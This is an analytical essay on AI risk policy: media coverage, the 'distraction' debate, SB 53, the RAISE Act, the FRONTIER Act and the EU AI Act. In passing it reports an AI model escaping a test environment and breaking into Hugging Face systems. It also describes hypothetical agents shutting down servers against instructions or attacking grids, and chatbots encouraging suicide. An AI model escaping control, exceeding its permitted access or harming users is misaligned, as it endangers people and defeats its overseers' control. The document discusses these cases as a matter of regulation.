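*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It sorted them into the MIT repository's seven domains, and an article could count under several. In American outlets, 37.3% of articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use and 20.2% discrimination. The domain that includes loss of control over AI appeared in 20.0%, but it also covers ordinary unreliability. Within that domain, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones focused on mass harm and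 extinction.

The sample excluded paywalled articles and ended in October 2024, almost two years before the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026. Coverage may have changed since. A more recent study, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

Whether present harms are losing media attention depends on whether we count the stories about them or measure their share of AI coverage. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks press reports, AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if incident stories doubled from 100 to 200 a month while all AI stories tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, the share would fall from 10% to under 7%. The other added stories might be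 about extinction, but they might equally be about new products or share prices.

Present harms also compete with one another for attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some have gained share while others have declined. Since the shares add up to 100%, a surge in stories about deepfakes will make some other theme appear neglected, even without any coverage of extinction risk.

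Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, 120 jobs and 98 human relationships. Existential risk was only about a tenth of the total, but it received far more attention than in the newspapers. Mollick's complaint may be fair about conversation inside the technology world but not about the daily press.

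### Laws, searches and grants

In late 2023 Grunewald, an AI governance researcher closer to the existential-risk camp, looked for signs of distraction outside opinion surveys. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on this review for part of its case against the distraction claim.

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and one concerned democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already working on present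 harms. Whether this was a sensible division of labour or a distraction depends on whether those bodies do the work.

Grunewald then compared Google searches for existential risk and other AI topics, using a statistical model that adjusted for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized swing), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, was 0.3 standard deviations higher. Interest in copyright was 0.3 lower, and interest in "AI ethics" was 0.1 lower. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These results can't establish cause, as Grunewald admitted, because the model assumes that nothing else drove interest in two of the topics at once, which something like a big lawsuit over training data could easily have done.

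The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

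These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but little else. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money may reflect priorities from before the warnings. Grunewald also chose well-known organisations, whose success is weak evidence of how smaller groups fared. The warnings might also have increased funding, if donors gave to the Algorithmic Justice League because AI was suddenly in the news.

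Much larger sums have since gone to the other camp. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that criticises one of the main arguments for existential risk, cites a gift of over $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, reported in 2024. That is about three times what the ten philanthropies had promised for work on present harms. The gift distracted from those harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded work on them, such as the Algorithmic Justice League's, rather than keeping the money or giving it to malaria research.

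The biggest gap in the evidence concerns political agendas. The same philosophy paper cites SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed largely at catastrophic risk, as a sign of growing concern among legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed several bills about deepfakes, but the legislature had spent time on it. The obvious way to find out whether such bills displace work on present harms would be to sort hearings and bills by subject over several years. Curl and Rozenshtein have already counted the state bills for 2025, so the material exists. A count would work best if it compared states whose politicians took up extinction warnings with similar states whose politicians didn't.

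There is even less evidence about staff. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article about elite universities becoming "fixated on the AI apocalypse". If talented students who would have studied algorithmic bias go into existential risk instead, the loss could last for decades. But some students who go into existential risk would otherwise have joined a bank or an AI company. Surveying graduates about what their second choice had been would be a cheap way to start gathering evidence.

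### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. Their version goes like this:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, (c) lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and (d) leads politicians to concentrate on possible future AI in their legislative proposals.
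2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To test the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction, and add that richer companies could also spend more on fixing present problems. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but this has long been true in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. As evidence that companies aren't steering debate towards the future, they cite Google's chief executive, who called biased output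 from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They cite Newsom's veto and Biden's executive order as evidence that politicians aren't doing so either.

They reject the second premise because attention to one risk doesn't always reduce attention to another. A warning about extinction can lead a reader to other risks, and rules for current systems may also reduce future dangers. But they accept that some distraction is possible. For instance, a developer worried about toxic output might clean up its training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

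The criticism of the second premise is convincing, but the criticism of the first is less so because it relies on single examples. Google apologised for its image generator because the failure was public and embarrassing, so the apology doesn't show what its lobbyists discuss in private. The reconstruction also makes the argument unnecessarily easy to defeat. Its first premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing, but the argument needs only one of them. If executives used talk of extinction to win self-regulation, that alone could harm people whom current systems mistreat, whatever happened to investment.

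Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported". That is a fair summary of the evidence, though "unsupported" does not mean "false". One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so critics will want to check the examples.

Grunewald came to think the argument about distraction was a waste of time, because people would stop having it if they agreed on how large each risk was. The podcast study offers some support. Koçak and colleagues found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their values. But two senators could agree on a 5% chance of disaster and still want to know whether last year's hearings on it had displaced hearings on welfare fraud software.

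### Do companies talk up catastrophe to protect themselves?

Many critics also question the motives of those who warn of catastrophe. Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), asked why billionaires would warn people about their own products. She was writing in September 2026, the same week that technology executives called for a slowdown, and found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

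*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions of the charge that AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe for their own benefit. One is that they are advertising, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone must also be good at office work. Another is that they want to keep plagiarism and water use out of the news. The most popular is that they want rules so strict that only a few large companies can meet them. Alexander thinks all of these are "clearly false".

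His best evidence is that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the dangers of AI years before he founded the company, so it is hard to see how he could have been protecting it. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence and its dangers in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

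Alexander also points to people with no product to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to give his warnings, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. People who resign in protest are bound to be worried, so their views are weak evidence of what those who stayed think. The survey is stronger evidence, and makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear.

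But companies can use a fear they didn't invent. Alexander himself retells a *New Yorker* story about a 2017 presentation at OpenAI, where an adviser proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent a catastrophic arms race. According to the adviser, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. If that account is right, the discussion involved both sincere alarm and commercial calculation.

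Lennard sets aside what executives really believe and says that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. Her argument doesn't depend on insincerity, so evidence that Amodei meant what he said in 2013 doesn't answer it. If a chief executive who honestly fears extinction gets an hour with a senator and spends all of it on extinction, the company avoids an uncomfortable discussion of its data centres without anyone lying.

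Whether the warnings are convenient is a separate factual question, and Lennard's own examples count against her. Opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew while executives were talking about extinction, so the warnings did not stop it. She also concedes that AI shares fell in the days after the latest warnings, which is evidence against the advertising theory, though a few days of trading can't show what investors will do over a year. Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", and Swoboda and colleagues similarly think that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. They may be right, but this is the weakest part of the defence, because companies do adopt bad strategies.

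A better test would compare what companies say about catastrophe with what they lobby for. If a company warns about extinction and also spends heavily to defeat rules on copyright or chatbots for children, its warnings deserve more suspicion as a guide to legislation, though they could still be true.

The opposite message suits other companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was releasing powerful models for anyone to download, and rules against catastrophic misuse might have stopped those releases. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. These business interests don't refute Clegg's or LeCun's views, but a critic who dismisses Amodei's fears because of his business would have to dismiss their confidence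 for the same reason.

### Can present harms crowd out catastrophic ones?

If attention is scarce, talk of present harms could also draw attention away from catastrophic risks. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, since one group in each experiment read only about immediate harms, but their paper evaluates only whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The answer to that question wouldn't settle the reverse one, because a dramatic threat might stick in people's minds in a way that a familiar one does not.

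Politicians have used smaller harms as an argument against laws on catastrophic risks. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said it overlooked the risks from smaller, specialised models and the burden on California's companies. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Its committee still accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. These cases don't show that the argument changed the outcome, since Newsom might have vetoed the bill for the sake of the companies alone.

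Guilt by association could also draw attention away from some AI risks. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets often presented bias in AI as a left-wing plot to make chatbots "woke". A conservative senator who thinks AI safety is part of that plot may refuse a meeting about engineered viruses. Liberals might come to distrust AI safety if they associate it with billionaires, although YouGov's figures suggest that so far they have become more worried about extinction.

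Campaigners may also stop talking about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children mobilised people most, and those about existential risk did so least. If campaigners act on these findings, organisations that exist to prevent extinction will spend their money publicising unemployment and unsafe chatbots. That could win support for rules that address both these harms and extinction risk, but voters might be satisfied with a law on chatbots and not ask for more.

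## What do laws built around catastrophic risk leave out?

A law's definition of the danger it targets determines which companies it covers, what they must test, which incidents they must report and, in a federal law, which state laws it overrides. Several American laws and bills now define the danger from advanced AI as catastrophic risk. The best known is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the policy group Center Forward (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers.

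### SB 53 clause by clause

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on the term "catastrophic risk". A danger has to meet every part of the definition to count.

- Source: the risk must come from a frontier model, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- Size: the model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
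- Single incident: all of that harm must come from one event.
- Route: the model must do one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
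- Exclusions: the risk does not count if it comes from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, or from a combination with other software in which the model made no material contribution to the harm.

SB 53's size threshold is fairly low. On the Delphi study's scale, 51 deaths would be "substantial", two levels below a catastrophe. The law is narrow mainly because of its single-incident rule and its list of routes to harm.

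A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. The developer sets its own risk thresholds in the plan. It could comply fully without testing whether its chatbot flatters users, and OpenAI's release process lacked such a test in April 2025.

Reportable incidents have a separate definition, which is wider in one respect. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a loss of control that causes even one death or injury. In the hypothetical hospital attack described earlier, two patients died after an agent shut down a server it had been told to leave alone. Two deaths are far below the catastrophic threshold, but the developer might well have to report the incident.

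The same definition can exclude a serious warning sign. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The incident caused no known deaths or injuries, so SB 53 probably did not require a report unless the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

### Four cases

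Suppose an AI agent attacks a power grid on its own and 60 hospital patients die in the blackout. This meets every part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If hackers instead directed every step of the attack and used the model only to write code, the same 60 people would die, but the attack would fall outside the definition because humans oversaw the model and SB 53's list of weapons does not include cyber weapons. The second case is closer to what has happened so far, since the hackers who attacked American water systems in August 2026 used an AI-generated script.

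A biased hiring tool that wrongly rejected 200,000 applicants over five years and cost them $2 billion in wages would meet almost none of the criteria for catastrophic risk. Lost wages are not property damage in the ordinary sense, each rejection is a separate decision, and discrimination is not one of the listed routes to harm.

The chatbot case comes closer to qualifying. Suppose 60 people die by suicide in one year after long conversations with the same chatbot, which encouraged them to kill themselves. The total is above 50, but the deaths are separate events. A lawyer could argue that the single incident was the company's release of one faulty update. Even then, the harm would have to come about in one of the ways the law lists, and encouraging suicide is not among the listed crimes.

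Gradual job loss is furthest from the definition. If two million office workers lose their jobs over five years because their employers buy AI systems, the employers may have acted lawfully, and nobody could point to an incident.

| Case | Over the size threshold? | Single incident? | Listed route? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent attacks a grid by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hackers direct the attack and AI writes the code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
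| Biased hiring tool | No | No | No | No |
| 60 separate deaths linked to a chatbot | Only in total | Probably not | No | No |
| Gradual job loss | No | No | No | No |

Some of the excluded harms are as severe as the covered ones. The hackers' attack, for example, is as deadly as the agent's. The single-incident rule also excludes most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many disruptions weaken a society until it collapses. SB 53 might cover the cyberattack that triggers the collapse, but not the decades of fraud, surveillance and unemployment that left the society unable to recover. Gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a final shock, would be outside the definition even if it were permanent and worldwide.

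New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The four cases should have much the same outcomes under both laws.

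### Pressure on state laws from Washington

A narrow state law does little to prevent the same state from passing others, but a federal law can block state laws through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. In 2025 members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposal from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

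President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI rules would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The standard would displace state laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave the states some powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts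 with federal regulation.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC later made the same objection to the FTC's theory. Butler is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a state may still change its law to avoid a lawsuit or losing money. Colorado's original act, passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

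The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025. But the episode matters for anyone who expects other laws to deal with lesser harms, because the act was one of the few laws that directly addressed biased hiring tools.

### The June draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), describes it as a way to make the leading state rules national. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft also covered some lesser harms. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists provisions on fraud, education,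 the workforce and whistleblower protection.

In exchange, the draft would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also described a three-year restriction. The law firm DLA Piper thought the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which Illinois legislators had passed that spring. But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as Illinois's. DLA Piper's reading is more plausible, because the sponsors later named those three laws as the targets of a narrower clause.

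The Washington Examiner found opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour. A union that wanted limits on replacing workers would have gained little from rules about catastrophic risk, and the draft's provisions on workers covered only workforce development and training. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. That objection seems too broad if the draft barred only state laws on model development, since a state could still have punished an employer for using a biased tool. The objection is stronger for a child-safety law that requires a developer to train or test its chatbot differently.

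Safety groups also criticized the draft. Roll Call reported one group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". LawAI, a legal research group, advised Congress not to pass it in that form, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Consumer advocates and safety researchers therefore wanted some of the same changes, although they worried about different harms.

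### What the FRONTIER Act would change

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds and single-incident rule as SB 53, but adds help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available". The hacker-directed attack on the grid would therefore probably count, but the other three cases would still fall outside the definition.

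The bill also improves on SB 53's incident reporting. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if it hurt no one, so they would have to report an escape like the one in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended the bill's focus on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

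The heavier duties would apply to a frontier developer that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would cover a heavily funded start-up with $100 million in revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its heavier duties, but not a profitable company that earned $600 million last year and had spent only $800 million on AI development.

Only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

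The standard for those assessments can leave out lesser harms. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings $10 billion in benefits, $2 billion in expected catastrophic harm and $9 billion in fraud and other ordinary harms. The precautions would be acceptable because the benefits exceed the expected catastrophic harm, even though society would be $1 billion worse off overall. Regulators could avoid this by subtracting ordinary harms from the benefits first, but the standard does not require them to.

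### The preemption clause

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill doesn't name any of the three, and a court might have to decide whether "new" exempts existing duties.

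States would keep their general laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, rules for their own purchasing, and laws protecting minors. This answers much of Haworth's objection to the June draft. A state could still punish an employer for using a biased hiring tool or require parental controls on chatbots. It could also tax companies that replace workers with AI, since none of the three areas concerns employment.

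Adults who use chatbots have less certain protection than minors. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would stop states from requiring developers to report certain incidents, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a state required developers to report every case in which a chatbot's suicide safeguards failed and an adult user died, a developer could argue that Congress had displaced the rule. The exception for minors would not help the state.

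The federal government would not collect these reports either, because 60 separate deaths are not a catastrophic risk under the bill. A court might reject the developer's argument, since the clause's heading refers to "frontier AI" and Trahan's office says the whole section is about catastrophic risk. The state could also try to impose the duty on the company as the chatbot's operator. But adding a few words to the bill would remove the doubt.

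Small models raise a similar problem. The clause protects developers of any "AI model", while the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory might train a specialised biology model with far less computing power. If a court read the clause broadly, California could not demand a safety report on that model, and the federal government would not require one. A court could read the clause more narrowly here too, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as something that only frontier models cause. The states could then act, but each would have to pass its own law first.

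Groups that had criticised the June draft were divided over the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, welcomed its narrower preemption and strong auditing rules in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

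The complaint about whistleblowers is mostly right. The bill would let any member of the public, presumably including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who knew that the company was ignoring its own safety plan might have no incident to report, and the bill has no section on retaliation. The June draft protected whistleblowers, so passing only the narrower bill would leave those protections out. California's protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three preempted areas.

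### Trahan's November revisions

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach, which her new summary calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. Targeted News Service carried the opening of her office's release, which announced a summary and promised the full text later. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast still described the bill as being rewritten, so lawyers had only its stated aim to examine.

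| Proposal | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No state regulation of AI for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money, but no automatic repeal |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk |
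| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | Stronger state laws stand, weaker ones give way |

The wording will matter because a state law can be stronger in one way and weaker in another. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the July bill gives them 72 hours, but only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it would have to decide whether a later deadline outweighs better protection for employees. If it compared them clause by clause, California could keep its whistleblower rules and lose its 15-day deadline, which would probably be better for safety.

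A federal floor would let states adopt stricter rules on catastrophic risk. It would do less for people affected by lesser harms, since the July bill already left most of those harms to the states. It could settle the doubt about chatbot reports if Congress accepted that collecting more reports makes a state more protective.

None of this is law yet. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

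### The case for narrow laws

Supporters of narrow laws can argue that companies know whether and how these laws apply to them, whereas a duty to prevent all harm from AI would leave them guessing. This is more true of which companies are covered than of which risks are. A company can look up its revenue and estimate how much computing power it used, but it cannot count the deaths from an attack that has not happened, and lawyers could argue for years about what "meaningful human oversight" means.

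California's experience suggests that laws with light duties are easier to pass. Supporters also cite it to argue that narrow laws are easier to pass, but it provides little evidence for that, because the bill that failed was also built around catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The harms SB 1047 covered included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bills differed more in the duties they placed on companies. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their plans and follow them.

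Colorado is better evidence for the supporters. Its 2024 act covered many kinds of decisions and many companies, and legislators postponed it and then replaced it. California's SB 53 affected a few rich companies and took effect on time. Two states are a small sample, and companies objected to each law for different reasons, but a legislator who wanted a law in force quickly would have been wise to choose California's approach.

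The best argument for a narrow law is that other laws can deal with other harms. A rejected applicant can already sue an employer for discrimination, whether a manager or a program made the decision. Families are suing over chatbots. The European Union has separate rules for high-risk uses. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he signed a California law on companion chatbots that includes rules about suicidal users. At least in that case, passing a law on catastrophic risk did not stop legislators from dealing with a present harm.

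### When other laws cannot fill the gap

That argument fails for harms that no other law covers. American employers often have to give notice of mass layoffs, and people who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment benefits. But a firm that stops hiring junior staff because AI does their work doesn't have to give notice, and a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim benefits. Supporters of SB 53 could reasonably reply that an AI safety law is the wrong place to deal with this, but they would still need to say which law should.

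It also fails if Congress passes the narrow law while officials attack the others. Suppose Congress enacts the July bill and the Justice Department keeps suing states over discrimination laws. The bill would leave states free to regulate hiring tools, but a state that feared a lawsuit or a loss of broadband money might decide not to. Each policy might look limited on its own, but together they would leave the rejected applicant with less protection. Congress could prevent this by stating that no federal agency may penalise a state for using the powers the bill leaves to it.

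Even a good law on ordinary harms may not work if its enforcers cannot get evidence. Under the July bill, a large developer's auditor could examine records, staff and systems, but would report only on whether the company had followed its plan for catastrophic risks. If the auditor found thousands of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged delusions, the bill's list of required report contents would not cover them. A consumer protection agency with the power to act might therefore never learn of the problem.

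Legislators could close part of this gap without writing a law about every harm. For example, they could keep SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and also require a company to report when it has good reason to link one model to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a year, even if they came from separate incidents. The company would have to decide which deaths to count and would have a reason to avoid looking for them, so an outside auditor would need to check. This requirement would cover the 60 chatbot deaths, but the hiring tool and the two million lost jobs would need separate laws.

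## What happens when rules start from uses, rights or national security?

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing, and legislators added rules for the most advanced models only during the negotiations. On paper, it covers the biased hiring tool that SB 53 leaves out. But it has gaps of its own, as do the approaches of agencies that treat AI as a matter of national security and officials who rely on consumer protection law.

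### Sorting AI by what people do with it

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their behaviour. It classed a longer list of uses as "high-risk" because they could seriously damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In the final Act, the list includes software that ranks job applicants, assesses who can borrow money or helps the police evaluate evidence. Developers of such software must check their training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Developers of most other software, such as spam filters, have no new duties.

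This works much better for the biased hiring tool than a threshold of 50 deaths does. The developer's duties start before the tool rejects anyone, and they don't depend on how many people it later rejects.

This approach mostly doesn't cover job loss, because it applies to decisions about people who have rights. A company that buys AI to draft its letters and stops hiring clerks hasn't used AI for any purpose on the list. The graduate it would have hired is protected from discrimination but has no right to a job that no longer exists. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous it is.

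General-purpose models fitted the AI Act's use-based design badly. Suppose an employer in Lyon pastes 300 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten. The developer built the chatbot for almost any task, so it could not be classified by a single purpose, but screening job applicants is a high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the final Act, someone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can take on its provider's legal duties. The employer would then have to answer for training data it has never seen. A list of regulated uses also does little about someone who wants help designing a pathogen, because a terrorist would ignore the compliance requirements.

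OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during negotiations over the EU AI Act, and legislators responded by adding a second layer of rules for models. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

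Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum number of deaths or come from a single incident. But the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that bias fails this test because small, cheap models are biased too, even if its own model spreads the bias to far more people.

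### How the Code of Practice ranks risks

These duties are very general, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the work on safety gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model that the systemic-risk rules covered. Companies don't have to sign the code, but regulators will assume that those that follow it are complying with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign.

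The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models and not to finished systems such as hiring software. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks:

- Weapons: the model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down.
- Cyber offence: the model helps someone attack computer systems.
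- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company has to list the other risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. It then decides which of them are systemic, and only those need the full assessment. A company can therefore skip the full assessment for discrimination by its model if it concludes that the risk isn't systemic, but it can't exclude cyberattacks this way.

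The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included large-scale illegal discrimination among the main risks. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a separate list of risks that companies might consider. Civil liberties groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that this made fundamental rights optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act also objected. The final code is a compromise that requires companies to at least look for risks to rights but leaves discrimination off the main list.

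There is a reasonable case for the ranking. A developer can test whether a model knows how to culture a virus, but can't easily test how thousands of employers will use the model to choose staff. If the code required companies to fully assess every conceivable harm, they might do all the assessments badly.

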